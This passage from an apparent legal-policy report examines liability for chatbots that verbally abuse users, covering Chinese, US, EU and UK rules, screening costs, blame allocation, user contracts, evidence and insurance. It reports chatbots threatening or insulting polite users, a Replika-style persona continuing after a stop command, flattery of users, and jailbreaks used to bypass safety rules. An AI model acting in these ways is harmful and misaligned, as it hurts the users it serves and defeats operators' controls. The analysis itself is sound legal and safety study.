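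An abused user would start from a better position than Liang, who complained of a purely financial loss. The court said that such a loss does not by itself make a company's conduct unlawful, and contrasted it with harm to personality rights, which include dignity. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, goes further in a comment included in Song and Wu's article. He reads the duty on forbidden content as a duty to achieve a result, so the company is at fault as soon as its chatbot produces such content. If he is right, a fault rule works almost like strict liability for abuse that the law forbids. The court's own phrase, a strict duty of review, is milder, and under it a company that reviewed carefully but missed something might not be at fault.

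Even a successful claimant might receive little. Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages should be low and should not normally cover mental harm, because the provider is usually only negligent and few people see the output. This reasoning makes sense for false claims about third parties but fits abuse poorly, because the only person who sees the abuse is the user it hurts.

### China's rule against verbal abuse

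China has since issued regulations that ban verbal abuse of users. On April 10, 2026, five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15. Article 8 forbids providers to generate content that encourages suicide or self-harm, or that "damages users' dignity and mental health through verbal abuse", as translated in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Article 8 protects users of any age and applies even if nobody else saw the words.

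The measures apply to fewer services than the ban suggests. According to the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. The measures therefore cover a companion chatbot that calls its user worthless, but probably not the chatbot that threatened the woman over a spreadsheet or an assistant that tells a programmer to get lost, as Yuanbao did in January.

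Users of excluded services can still cite China's broader 2023 rules on generative AI, which bar providers from endangering other people's physical or mental health. But those rules don't mention verbal abuse of users.

The draft was broader. Its definition could have covered nearly all public chatbots, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The paper describes a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to draw the line by behavior instead of product type. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system recognizes the user's emotions, that recognition affects its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. This test would suit a companion that is too affectionate. A hostile chatbot does not write in an empathetic style, so it would have to meet both of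 the other criteria.

Besides avoiding forbidden words, covered companies must employ staff and technology suited to the size of the service, monitor it for faults, correct systematic errors and keep logs. They must offer an easy way to complain, state how long a reply will take, and report the outcome to the person who complained. They must let users leave a conversation when they ask, including by typing a keyword. If a company discovers a major safety risk, it must restrict or suspend the service and keep the records. It must also assess the service's safety before launch, and again once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

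When a user is in danger of suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, but the final text doesn't.

China's fines for breaking its rules on AI companions are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or for refusing to correct a problem, and $15,000 to $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company would worry more about an order to stop registering new users or to close the service. Latham & Watkins also think the rules are unlikely to reach companies abroad.

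The measures themselves don't give users a right to sue. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes a system centered on administrative enforcement. A user can still sue under the civil code, and in Cheng's view a breach of Article 8 would be enough to establish fault, but the user would also need to prove harm.

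### American, European and British rules

California's law on companion chatbots, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), lets users sue but doesn't forbid abuse, whereas China's does the reverse. Whatever the user's age, an operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users to a crisis service if they mention either. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also follow rules on sexual content and give reminders every three hours to take a break.

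Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. That would make small claims much easier to afford. But "Get lost" breaks no rule in the law, and even "Please die" would not prove a violation by itself, because the company must maintain a protocol, not guarantee that it works. The law also excludes bots used only for productivity or technical assistance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it is uncertain how the law applies to general-purpose chatbots.

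*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025) requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts. Reddy had expressed none, so this duty would not have applied to Gemini's message even if Gemini had counted as a companion. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, not to the user.

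Of the American proposals, the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would help an insulted adult most. It would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, which it defines to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". It counts emotional distress and reputational injury as harm, so the woman with the spreadsheet could claim without a physical injury. It would also void terms of service that take away the right to sue. Her claim could still fail because some of the harm on the bill's list must be "highly offensive to a reasonable person", and it is unclear whether this condition applies to distress or only to distorting how someone behaves. She would normally also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

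The other federal bill, the US Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), the GUARD Act, is mainly about children. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Adults would get only a notice. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that chatbots would have to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. In June the House passed a separate package on children's online safety, but without the duty of care that senators wanted, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026).

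Florida is trying to establish a duty of care without a new statute. On June 1, 2026, the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking civil penalties and a court order (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Some of the alleged harms concern adults. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* quotes a passage about shootings, suicides and professionals who "have suffered public humiliation", but the passage doesn't mention a chatbot insulting its own user. The Florida Attorney General brought the case in the public interest, so an abused user would have to sue separately, but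 a ruling that OpenAI owes its users a duty of care would help that user.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human (IAPP). It also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that pressed someone toward suicide might fall under that ban, but an insult that only hurt the user's feelings would not. Users can complain to a regulator, but to seek compensation they have to use the product liability directive, data protection law or national law.

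Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, covers search engines and services on which users encounter other users' content. So it covers Grok's public posts on X and a site where people share characters, but not a purely private exchange between one user and a chatbot that doesn't search the web. Companies must deal with illegal content, which can include threats and harassment of adults. To judge intent when content comes from a bot, the company considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. The regulator, Ofcom, enforces these duties, and users can't sue for a breach.

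| Law, bill or case | Does it cover abuse of adults? | Can the user sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, by companion-style services | No, but a breach may support a civil claim |
| California's SB 243 | Only suicide and self-harm content | Yes |
| New York's companion law | No, only the response to users who mention suicide or self-harm | No |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Yes, if it causes a listed harm | Yes |
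| GUARD Act (proposed) | No | No, as introduced |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Not specifically | No, the state is the plaintiff |
| EU AI Act | Only harmful manipulation | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Only illegal content on covered services | No |

Singer and Sheehan call the Chinese and Californian approaches parallel experiments and suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals. For liability to help people like Reddy, a state would have to combine China's prohibition with California's right to sue, and apply both to general-purpose chatbots. Among these measures, only the AI LEAD Act comes close to doing this.

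### Testing and screening

A careful company would test for hostile output before release. It can have other AI models simulate thousands of users who are polite, impatient, abusive or distressed, and continue each conversation for 50 turns or more. Some simulated users should have tasks that the chatbot keeps failing, since real users lose patience when that happens. Software then searches the replies for threats and insults, and people check what it flags. The company should repeat the tests after every update to the model or the system prompt, because a small change to either can alter how the chatbot behaves.

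Simulating conversations is cheap by industry standards. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent to generate, 100,000 conversations with 30 chatbot replies each would cost about $3,000, or perhaps twice that once the simulated users' messages are included.

However, testing can't prove that a chatbot will never abuse a user. If n independent tests produce no abusive replies, a company can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Three million clean replies would therefore support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. A claim of one in ten million would require 30 million, and the test prompts would have to resemble what real users write. It makes more sense to concentrate on the conditions that make abuse more likely and rely on screening for the rest.

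Vendors publish little about whether their models become abusive toward polite users. Their safety reports mostly measure whether a model will write harassment when asked. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Although those tests concerned users in crisis, they show that a company can measure how its model treats users and publish the results.

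The best public figures on screening concern a different danger. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check conversations for help with chemical and other weapons. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's rules from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing required by 23.7%. Anthropic has since described a version that needs less computing and wrongly refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

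Filters for abuse may do worse, because insults depend more on context. When Namvarpour and colleagues had a language model pick out reviews that complained of harassment by Replika, 23% of the reviews it picked were false alarms. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, most messages that only the moderation filter flagged as harassment were not aimed at the chatbot. A filter on the chatbot's messages must likewise distinguish a threat to the user from a villain's line in a story.

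### Personas, reported falsehoods and complaints

An operator can offer a chatbot character such as a "brutal accountant" without being careless if the user knowingly chooses it and the operator sets limits. The character can ridicule her expenses, but it should not threaten her, urge her to hurt herself or use information about her workplace. The operator should also use software to enforce the user's command to stop, because a model playing a cruel character may continue after the command, as Replika sometimes did.

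If users write the characters, the operator should test each character before publishing it, and again when people complain. Hogan Lovells report that the Hangzhou Internet Court found an AI platform liable for failing to take reasonable care after the platform let users create and share models that generated images of the superhero Ultraman. That was a copyright case, but the platform's position resembles that of a company that hosts and promotes other people's abusive characters.

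When someone reports a false claim about a person, the company should follow a different procedure. An employee should check the claim, delete it from stored chats, block it in new answers, and then ask the chatbot the same question in many ways. By the rule of thumb above, a thousand answers without the claim would suggest that it appears in fewer than 0.3% of replies. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a filter that worked on one version's wording may miss the next version's.

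Complaints about abuse are the best warning a company gets, because users report what testers never see. Staff should read those about suicide or threats the same day, and someone should count the rest, so that the company notices when forty similar reports arrive in a month, even if each goes to a different employee. For each report, the company should preserve the full conversation, the system prompt, the model version and the settings. Ivy Liang similarly advises companies to keep incident logs and dated copies of their warnings. A company needs such records to prove that it was careful, though they can also be used as evidence that it wasn't. Keeping them for a limited time and restricting who can read them would reduce the harm to users' privacy.

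### A worked example

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot sends a billion replies a day, and one in ten million abuses a user who did nothing to provoke it. That makes 100 abusive replies a day, of which a filter would catch 95. These figures are illustrative, except for the filter's false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which is Anthropic's.

Screening costs a thousandth of a cent per reply, or $10,000 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the filter also stops 500,000 harmless replies a day, which the software then rewrites. If the extra computing and the user's short wait cost half a cent per rewritten reply, that adds $2,500. The total is $12,500 a day, or about $132 for each abusive reply that the filter stops.

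Hand's formula weighs the filter's cost against the harm it prevents. Suppose an abusive reply causes the average user $50 worth of upset, and one user in 500 develops an illness that costs $50,000 in treatment, lost income and suffering. The illness adds an average of $100, so each abusive reply does $150 of harm. The filter prevents 95 × $150 = $14,250 of harm a day and costs $12,500, so a company that leaves it out is careless, though only just. If the illness affected one user in 1,000 instead, the filter would prevent $9,500 of harm and reasonable care would not require it. Nobody has measured how often abuse by a chatbot makes people ill, so a real court would have to guess the rate, even though the outcome depends on it.

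The cost of screening is just as important. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent and a filter adds 23.7%, as Anthropic's first version did, screening a billion replies a day would cost $237,000, or about $2,500 for each abusive reply stopped. But a vendor that already screens replies for weapons or sexual content can add abuse for much less. Only that additional cost counts as the burden, so a large vendor would find it hard to argue that screening for abuse is too expensive.

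The filter also flags roughly 500,000 replies each day, of which only 95, or about one in 5,000, are really abusive. No staff could read them all, so the software has to act by itself, and a recorded flag alone is poor evidence that anyone at the company knew about a threat.

### A companion app for children

Now suppose that a companion app for children sends 10 million replies a day. Its characters have long, emotional conversations, so abuse is more common, at one reply in 100,000. That also comes to 100 abusive replies a day, but the same filter has far fewer harmless replies to check.

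The company could also choose a stricter setting that catches 99 abusive replies instead of 95 but stops 1% of harmless ones.

| | General chatbot | Children's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Replies a day | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Abusive replies a day | 100 | 100 |
| Daily cost of the ordinary filter | $12,500 | $125 |
| Cost per abusive reply stopped | $132 | $1.32 |
| Extra daily cost of the stricter setting | $47,500 | $475 |
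| Cost per additional abusive reply stopped | $11,875 | $119 |

At $150 of harm per abusive reply, the stricter setting is clearly not worthwhile for the general chatbot. It is worthwhile for the children's app, where abuse is more common, even if abuse hurts a child no more than an adult. The company should assume that it might hurt a child more, since there is so little evidence about minors. The size of the service doesn't change the result, because a companion app with ten times as many users would pay ten times as much and prevent ten times the harm. A small company therefore can't argue that it is too small to need a filter.

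The calculation covers only unprovoked insults and threats. A companion chatbot for children also has to recognize when a user is in danger, which costs more because a trained person may have to respond. A jury is also unlikely to apply the formula as strictly when the victim is a child. If a company had concluded in a memo that some children's distress was too expensive to prevent, that memo would probably hurt its case in court.

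### Would strict duties make chatbots bland?

Strict duties could lead companies to build chatbots that avoid anything harsh. Such a chatbot would be useless for writing a murderer's dialogue and might refuse to tell a student that an essay is bad. Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, defended the fault rule partly because strict liability early in a technology's development could have a chilling effect. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that many proposals copy ineffective ideas from social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans. She counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears a patchwork of rules. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

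The objection is strongest against broad bans and against liability for any reply that upsets someone. It is weaker against a duty to take reasonable care, because a company can defend itself by showing that a stricter filter would have blocked too much. In the worked example, the company running the general chatbot should reject the stricter setting for that reason. A filter also doesn't have to produce a refusal, because the model can write another reply. Requiring companies to screen for serious abuse of the user is about as close as a rule could come to Ambrose's targeted safeguards.

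A company that fears suits over harsh words could train its chatbot to agree with everyone, which would be worse than making it bland. The companion studies found more harm from agreement than from hostility. The article of China's measures that forbids verbal abuse also forbids companies to pander excessively to users. A company should therefore test for both. It could present the chatbot with bad essays, risky investments and delusional plans, and count how often it plainly points out the problems, how often it flatters and how often it insults. A new filter that reduces insults but increases flattery replaces one danger with another that is harder to notice, because few users complain about praise.

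## Who pays: the developer, the operator, the persona's author or the user?

In the invented case, one company developed the model and another operates the chatbot, and either could have been careless. If a stranger had written the character, or the woman had provoked it, there would be more people to blame. She can sue several defendants at once, but she can't always make one pay for the others. In California, each careless defendant pays only its own share of damages for distress. If a jury blamed a bankrupt operator for 70% of her distress and the developer for 30%, she would collect only the developer's 30%. Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing in October 2026 suggests that this could happen. Under the EU's new product liability directive, each company liable for the same damage owes the user the full amount, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

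### The operator

The operator is the obvious defendant because it chose the model, wrote the instructions, receives the complaints and can filter replies before anyone sees them. It can argue in its defense that it gave harmless instructions to a model it did not train and can't inspect.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline seemed to blame its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled. The airline's page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot linked to, said customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

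Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

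The ruling is a good reply to any operator that blames its chatbot, though it doesn't bind other courts, and the woman, unlike Moffatt, did not rely on anything the chatbot told her. Rivers never asked who had built the software, which suggests an operator can't avoid a customer's claim by blaming its supplier.

An operator that has to pay may try to recover the money from the developer, and their contract will usually decide whether it can. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) confirm that the company's indemnity, its promise to cover business customers against certain claims, includes claims that output infringes intellectual property. That clause does not cover a claim that a chatbot threatened somebody.

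### The developer

One reason to make the developer pay is that it can retrain the model, and one correction protects every operator's users. But the developer may have thousands of business customers whose instructions it never reads. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), adds that strict liability could discourage AI systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial". His objection is weaker if the developer is liable only for carelessness.

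Product liability law has rules for companies that make only part of a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied Florida's version to Google. Under that version, a component maker is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm, or if it substantially participates in building the component into the product and the combination causes the harm.

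Garcia alleged that engineers first built the model behind Character.AI at Google, before they left to found Character Technologies. According to Fortune (2026), the families' lawyers say the founders left after Google refused to release their chatbot. Garcia also alleged that Google's cloud service provided specialized chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

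Conway held that the allegations, if true, amounted to substantial participation. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with a carmaker was not enough by itself. She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, which Conway thought a jury could infer from Google's internal research on the dangers of an earlier model. It also requires substantial help. Routine business services don't count, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

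Google and the founders joined the settlement in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, so nobody has tested these allegations at trial. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concludes from the ruling that the entire AI supply chain could end up in court. That may be too broad, because Google's position was unusual. It had employed the founders and rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of operators looks more like the maker of the car seats.

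The woman with the spreadsheet would therefore do better to argue that the model itself was defective. That argument is strong if the model threatens polite users even under harmless instructions. If the operator had told the model to treat users as a nuisance, the developer could blame the operator, and the EU directive gives component makers such a defense. But developers know that operators write personas, and in Lu and colleagues' tests a few lines of instructions undid much of a model's training, so a model that will threaten its user whenever an operator asks it to is arguably defective too.

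### When the operator alters an open model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and change it. If the operator fine-tuned such a model on old customer-service chats and this weakened its training against abuse, the operator would have created the defect. The EU directive treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable. A developer that publishes a model to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exemption.

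Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Developers of open models may cite this remark, but downloaded weights are the component itself rather than similar technology.

Fault is also easier to trace with open weights. Once the operator hands over its altered version, an expert can run the woman's conversation thousands of times through both that version and the original. If the original produces the abuse just as often, the operator's fine-tuning did not cause it, though the operator still chose the model.

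### The author of the persona

A person who writes a cruel character intends it to be cruel, while the developer and operator may not have. If he writes it to frighten a former girlfriend and sends her the link, he should be the main defendant, because he chose both the victim and the method.

The case against the persona's author is much weaker if he published "the brutal accountant" as a joke and never knew who used it. He wrote a name and a description, and the model generated the threats. Garcia alleged that custom characters on Character.AI depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. The operator could also test, limit or remove the character. The persona's author may also be impossible to find or unable to pay.

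### Provocation, jailbreaks and requested abuse

A company may argue that the user consented to the abuse, that she was partly at fault, or that her own actions caused it. If she consented, what she agreed to was not a wrong against her. If she was partly at fault, that usually only reduces her damages. For example, if a court set them at $2,000 and put 25% of the blame on her, she would receive $1,500. In a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, a careless plaintiff gets nothing in a negligence case. If the company's failure did not cause the abuse, the company owes nothing, however careless it was.

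If the woman swears at the chatbot after it has failed five times, and it then threatens her, she has not consented to the threat. Courts are sometimes lenient with people who lash out when provoked, because people lose their tempers. That reason does not apply to a program, and its vendor had months to prepare for rude customers. Her swearing may have made a hostile reply more likely, but that is at most a weak case of shared fault, because few people expect a spreadsheet tool to retaliate.

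Jailbreaking, or using a prompt designed to get around a model's rules, is more deliberate than insulting a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts, unlike insults, were concentrated in users' first messages. Many users also copied their jailbreaks, since 6,403 flagged messages contained only 2,199 different texts. A well-known jailbreak at the start of a transcript is therefore good evidence that the user planned it, while an insult in the twelfth message looks more like frustration. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, but breaking those terms doesn't show that the user caused the harm. She caused the threat if she used a jailbreak to make the chatbot threaten her. But if she used one to get an explicit story and the chatbot threatened her the next day over a formula, the jailbreak may have had nothing to do with the threat.

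In role-play, the company's best argument is that the user consented. A user who asks to play a prisoner facing a brutal guard can't complain when the guard insults her. But her consent covers only the kind of conduct she agreed to, and not a reply that leaves the fiction, for example by naming her real employer. It also ends when she tells the chatbot to stop. Because her character might beg the guard to stop as part of the story, the operator needs to provide a separate stop command. A child's consent counts for little, and a company should not rely on an adult's consent once she writes that she really wants to die.

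### What users sign

The woman probably accepted a contract when she opened her account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, warn that output may be "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive" and that customers use it at their "sole risk". They limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the limit at the greater of $100 or six months' payments. For a customer paying $20 a month, the limits are $240 for OpenAI and $120 for Anthropic.

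Anthropic's liability limit expressly covers negligence, while OpenAI's covers liability "under these terms", so a lawyer could argue that a negligence claim falls outside OpenAI's limit. A separate clause in Anthropic's terms excludes damages altogether, including under strict liability, as far as the law allows. Both contracts also protect the company's suppliers. If the operator's contract has a similar clause, the developer, as a supplier, may benefit from that contract's limit without having signed it.

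Under OpenAI's terms, users are responsible for "Content", which includes the chatbot's output. Read literally, the terms make the woman responsible for the threat against her. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found similar clauses in the terms of all six services they examined, including Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek. They object that users must answer for output they cannot control.

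Indemnities can also shift costs to users. OpenAI's American terms require an indemnity only from businesses, and only for third-party claims. Anthropic's terms require every customer to cover claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service, without mentioning third parties. A company could try to use such a clause against a user's own lawsuit, but courts usually read indemnities as covering only other people's claims unless the wording clearly says otherwise, and a judge would probably find that use grossly unfair.

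OpenAI's American users also agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They may still go to a small claims court, but they can't join a class action. Doe (2025), a mother who testified to the US Senate about Character.AI's effect on her son, said the company had forced her family into arbitration. The company relied on a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100.

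### What the law lets a company exclude

American courts enforce many but not all of these clauses. California law, which governs OpenAI's American terms, voids contracts that excuse a company from its own fraud, willful injury or violations of law. California's Supreme Court held in 2007 that a release generally can't cover future gross negligence. A $100 limit might therefore hold if the woman received the first abusive reply in a million, but not if the operator had ignored forty complaints. Courts also tend to reject disclaimers when a defective product physically injures a consumer. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, though a company may argue that a child who kept using the app hasn't done so.

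In the EU, an unfair term in a standard contract doesn't bind a consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive on unfair terms lists examples that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or personal injury and clauses that hinder people from going to court. A company also can't use its terms to escape the product liability directive or the GDPR.

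Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars businesses from excluding or limiting their liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and it counts "any impairment of physical or mental condition" as injury. Under the act, a customer doesn't accept a risk merely by agreeing to a term about it. A $100 limit on liability therefore wouldn't bind a British user who became ill because of a company's negligence. A user who suffered milder distress would have to show that the limit was unfair.

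OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Britain and Switzerland, reflect these laws. The $100 limit and the indemnity apply only to business use. Users can go to their local courts under local law, and OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care". Pandit and colleagues read the six services' terms from the position of an EU consumer and found no assurance of accuracy in any of them. The two findings are compatible, because a company can promise to be careful without promising that every answer will be right.

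### Proving what the chatbot wrote

A user who sues has to prove what appeared on her screen. The company may suggest that she faked her screenshot, since anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser and photograph the result. Rivers accepted Moffatt's screenshot, but it helped that Moffatt had emailed it to Air Canada a year before the ruling and that an employee had replied that the chatbot's words were "misleading". The tribunal can also accept evidence that a court would exclude.

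The woman should therefore send the company her screenshot the same day and ask it to confirm and preserve the conversation. A public link to the chat or an official export of her account data is better evidence than a screenshot, because both come from the company. A screen recording or a colleague who saw the message would also help. She should not delete the chat, even if she can't bear to look at it.

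The company may answer a user's complaint by saying that its engineers could not reproduce the threat. If the chatbot produces such a threat once in a million tries, 1,000 tries would produce none 99.9% of the time, so the engineers' failure would be almost no evidence that the user invented it. The failure would be good evidence against her if she claimed that the chatbot threatened her every time she asked about formulas.

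Her biggest difficulty is that the company has the logs. In Europe, she can demand a copy of her personal data under the GDPR. In an American court, she can request the logs in discovery, and a judge can penalize a company that deletes them after it should have expected a lawsuit. Rivers similarly held missing evidence against Air Canada. The airline gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so he inferred that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. The company also needs full logs if it wants to blame the user, because automatic flags are unreliable. In a sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, their phrase list was right about jailbreaks 82% of the time but about insults only 30%.

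### When a claim costs more than it is worth

If the woman's claim is worth $2,000 and she has a one-in-four chance of winning, a lawyer who takes a third of any award could expect about $167, which might pay for half an hour's work. Hiring an expert on language models would cost far more than the whole claim.

Moffatt avoided this problem by going to a small-claims tribunal without a lawyer. The tribunal decided the case on documents alone, and the fees were C$125. That worked because the screenshot and the airline's web page were enough to prove the mistake. The woman would need test results and complaint records to prove carelessness, but small claims courts usually offer little or no discovery.

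If hardly anyone sues, the threat of liability won't make companies careful. In the earlier example of a general chatbot, 100 users a day suffered an average of $150 in harm each, or about $5.5 million a year in total. If one in a thousand of those users won $150, the company would pay about $5,500 a year, while the filter that would have protected most of the harmed users costs about $4.6 million.

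A class action could combine thousands of small claims, but American courts allow one for damages only if the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Abused users would have received different messages after different prompts and reacted differently. A class is more realistic when everyone has the same complaint, for example that a companion app falsely advertised its characters as safe. Class waivers block many of these suits. Some lawyers respond by filing thousands of separate arbitrations, because the company often has to pay a fee for each. OpenAI's terms reduce those fees by grouping similar cases into batches of up to 50 that share one set of fees, so 1,000 claims could become 20 proceedings. In the EU, approved organizations such as noyb can sue on behalf of groups of consumers.

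Regulators can demand logs and look for patterns across all users, and a user's contract with the company doesn't bind them. But they choose their own priorities, and they can be slow, as Holmen has found. Any fine normally goes to the state.

The woman would get more help from a law that extended a fixed sum, such as the $1,000 in California's companion chatbot law, to serious abuse. She would not have to put a dollar figure on a week of bad sleep, and the company would pay her lawyer if she won. Most people never claim. If 15% of the 36,500 users abused in a year did, the company would owe about $5.5 million, which matches the harm. If all of them claimed, it would owe $36.5 million, which is excessive, so legislators could limit the total. They could also add an exception for users who asked for the abuse.

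### What insurers do

Businesses usually buy insurance against claims like these, and for years their ordinary policies neither included nor excluded AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have become nervous about this "silent AI" cover because they have few past losses on which to base a price, and because one faulty system can cause thousands of identical claims at once. A bad update to a popular model could expose hundreds of operators to such claims on the same day.

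In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create content or responses, and therefore chatbots.

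The insurer Berkley had gone further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion. It applies to policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans, and excludes claims over content that a business created or distributed with AI.

Nobody quoted by Insurance Journal in July knew how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but she thought some would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. Some British insurers now cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber and technology policies may still pay for some AI losses that general policies exclude.

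For the woman with the spreadsheet, the exclusions would mainly affect her claim over the false statement about fraud, if somebody else read it. General liability policies often don't cover distress without a bodily injury, so her claim over the threat might have been uninsured even without the exclusions. Google can pay a judgment without insurance, but a small operator may not be able to, and its customers would then have to seek compensation from the developer.
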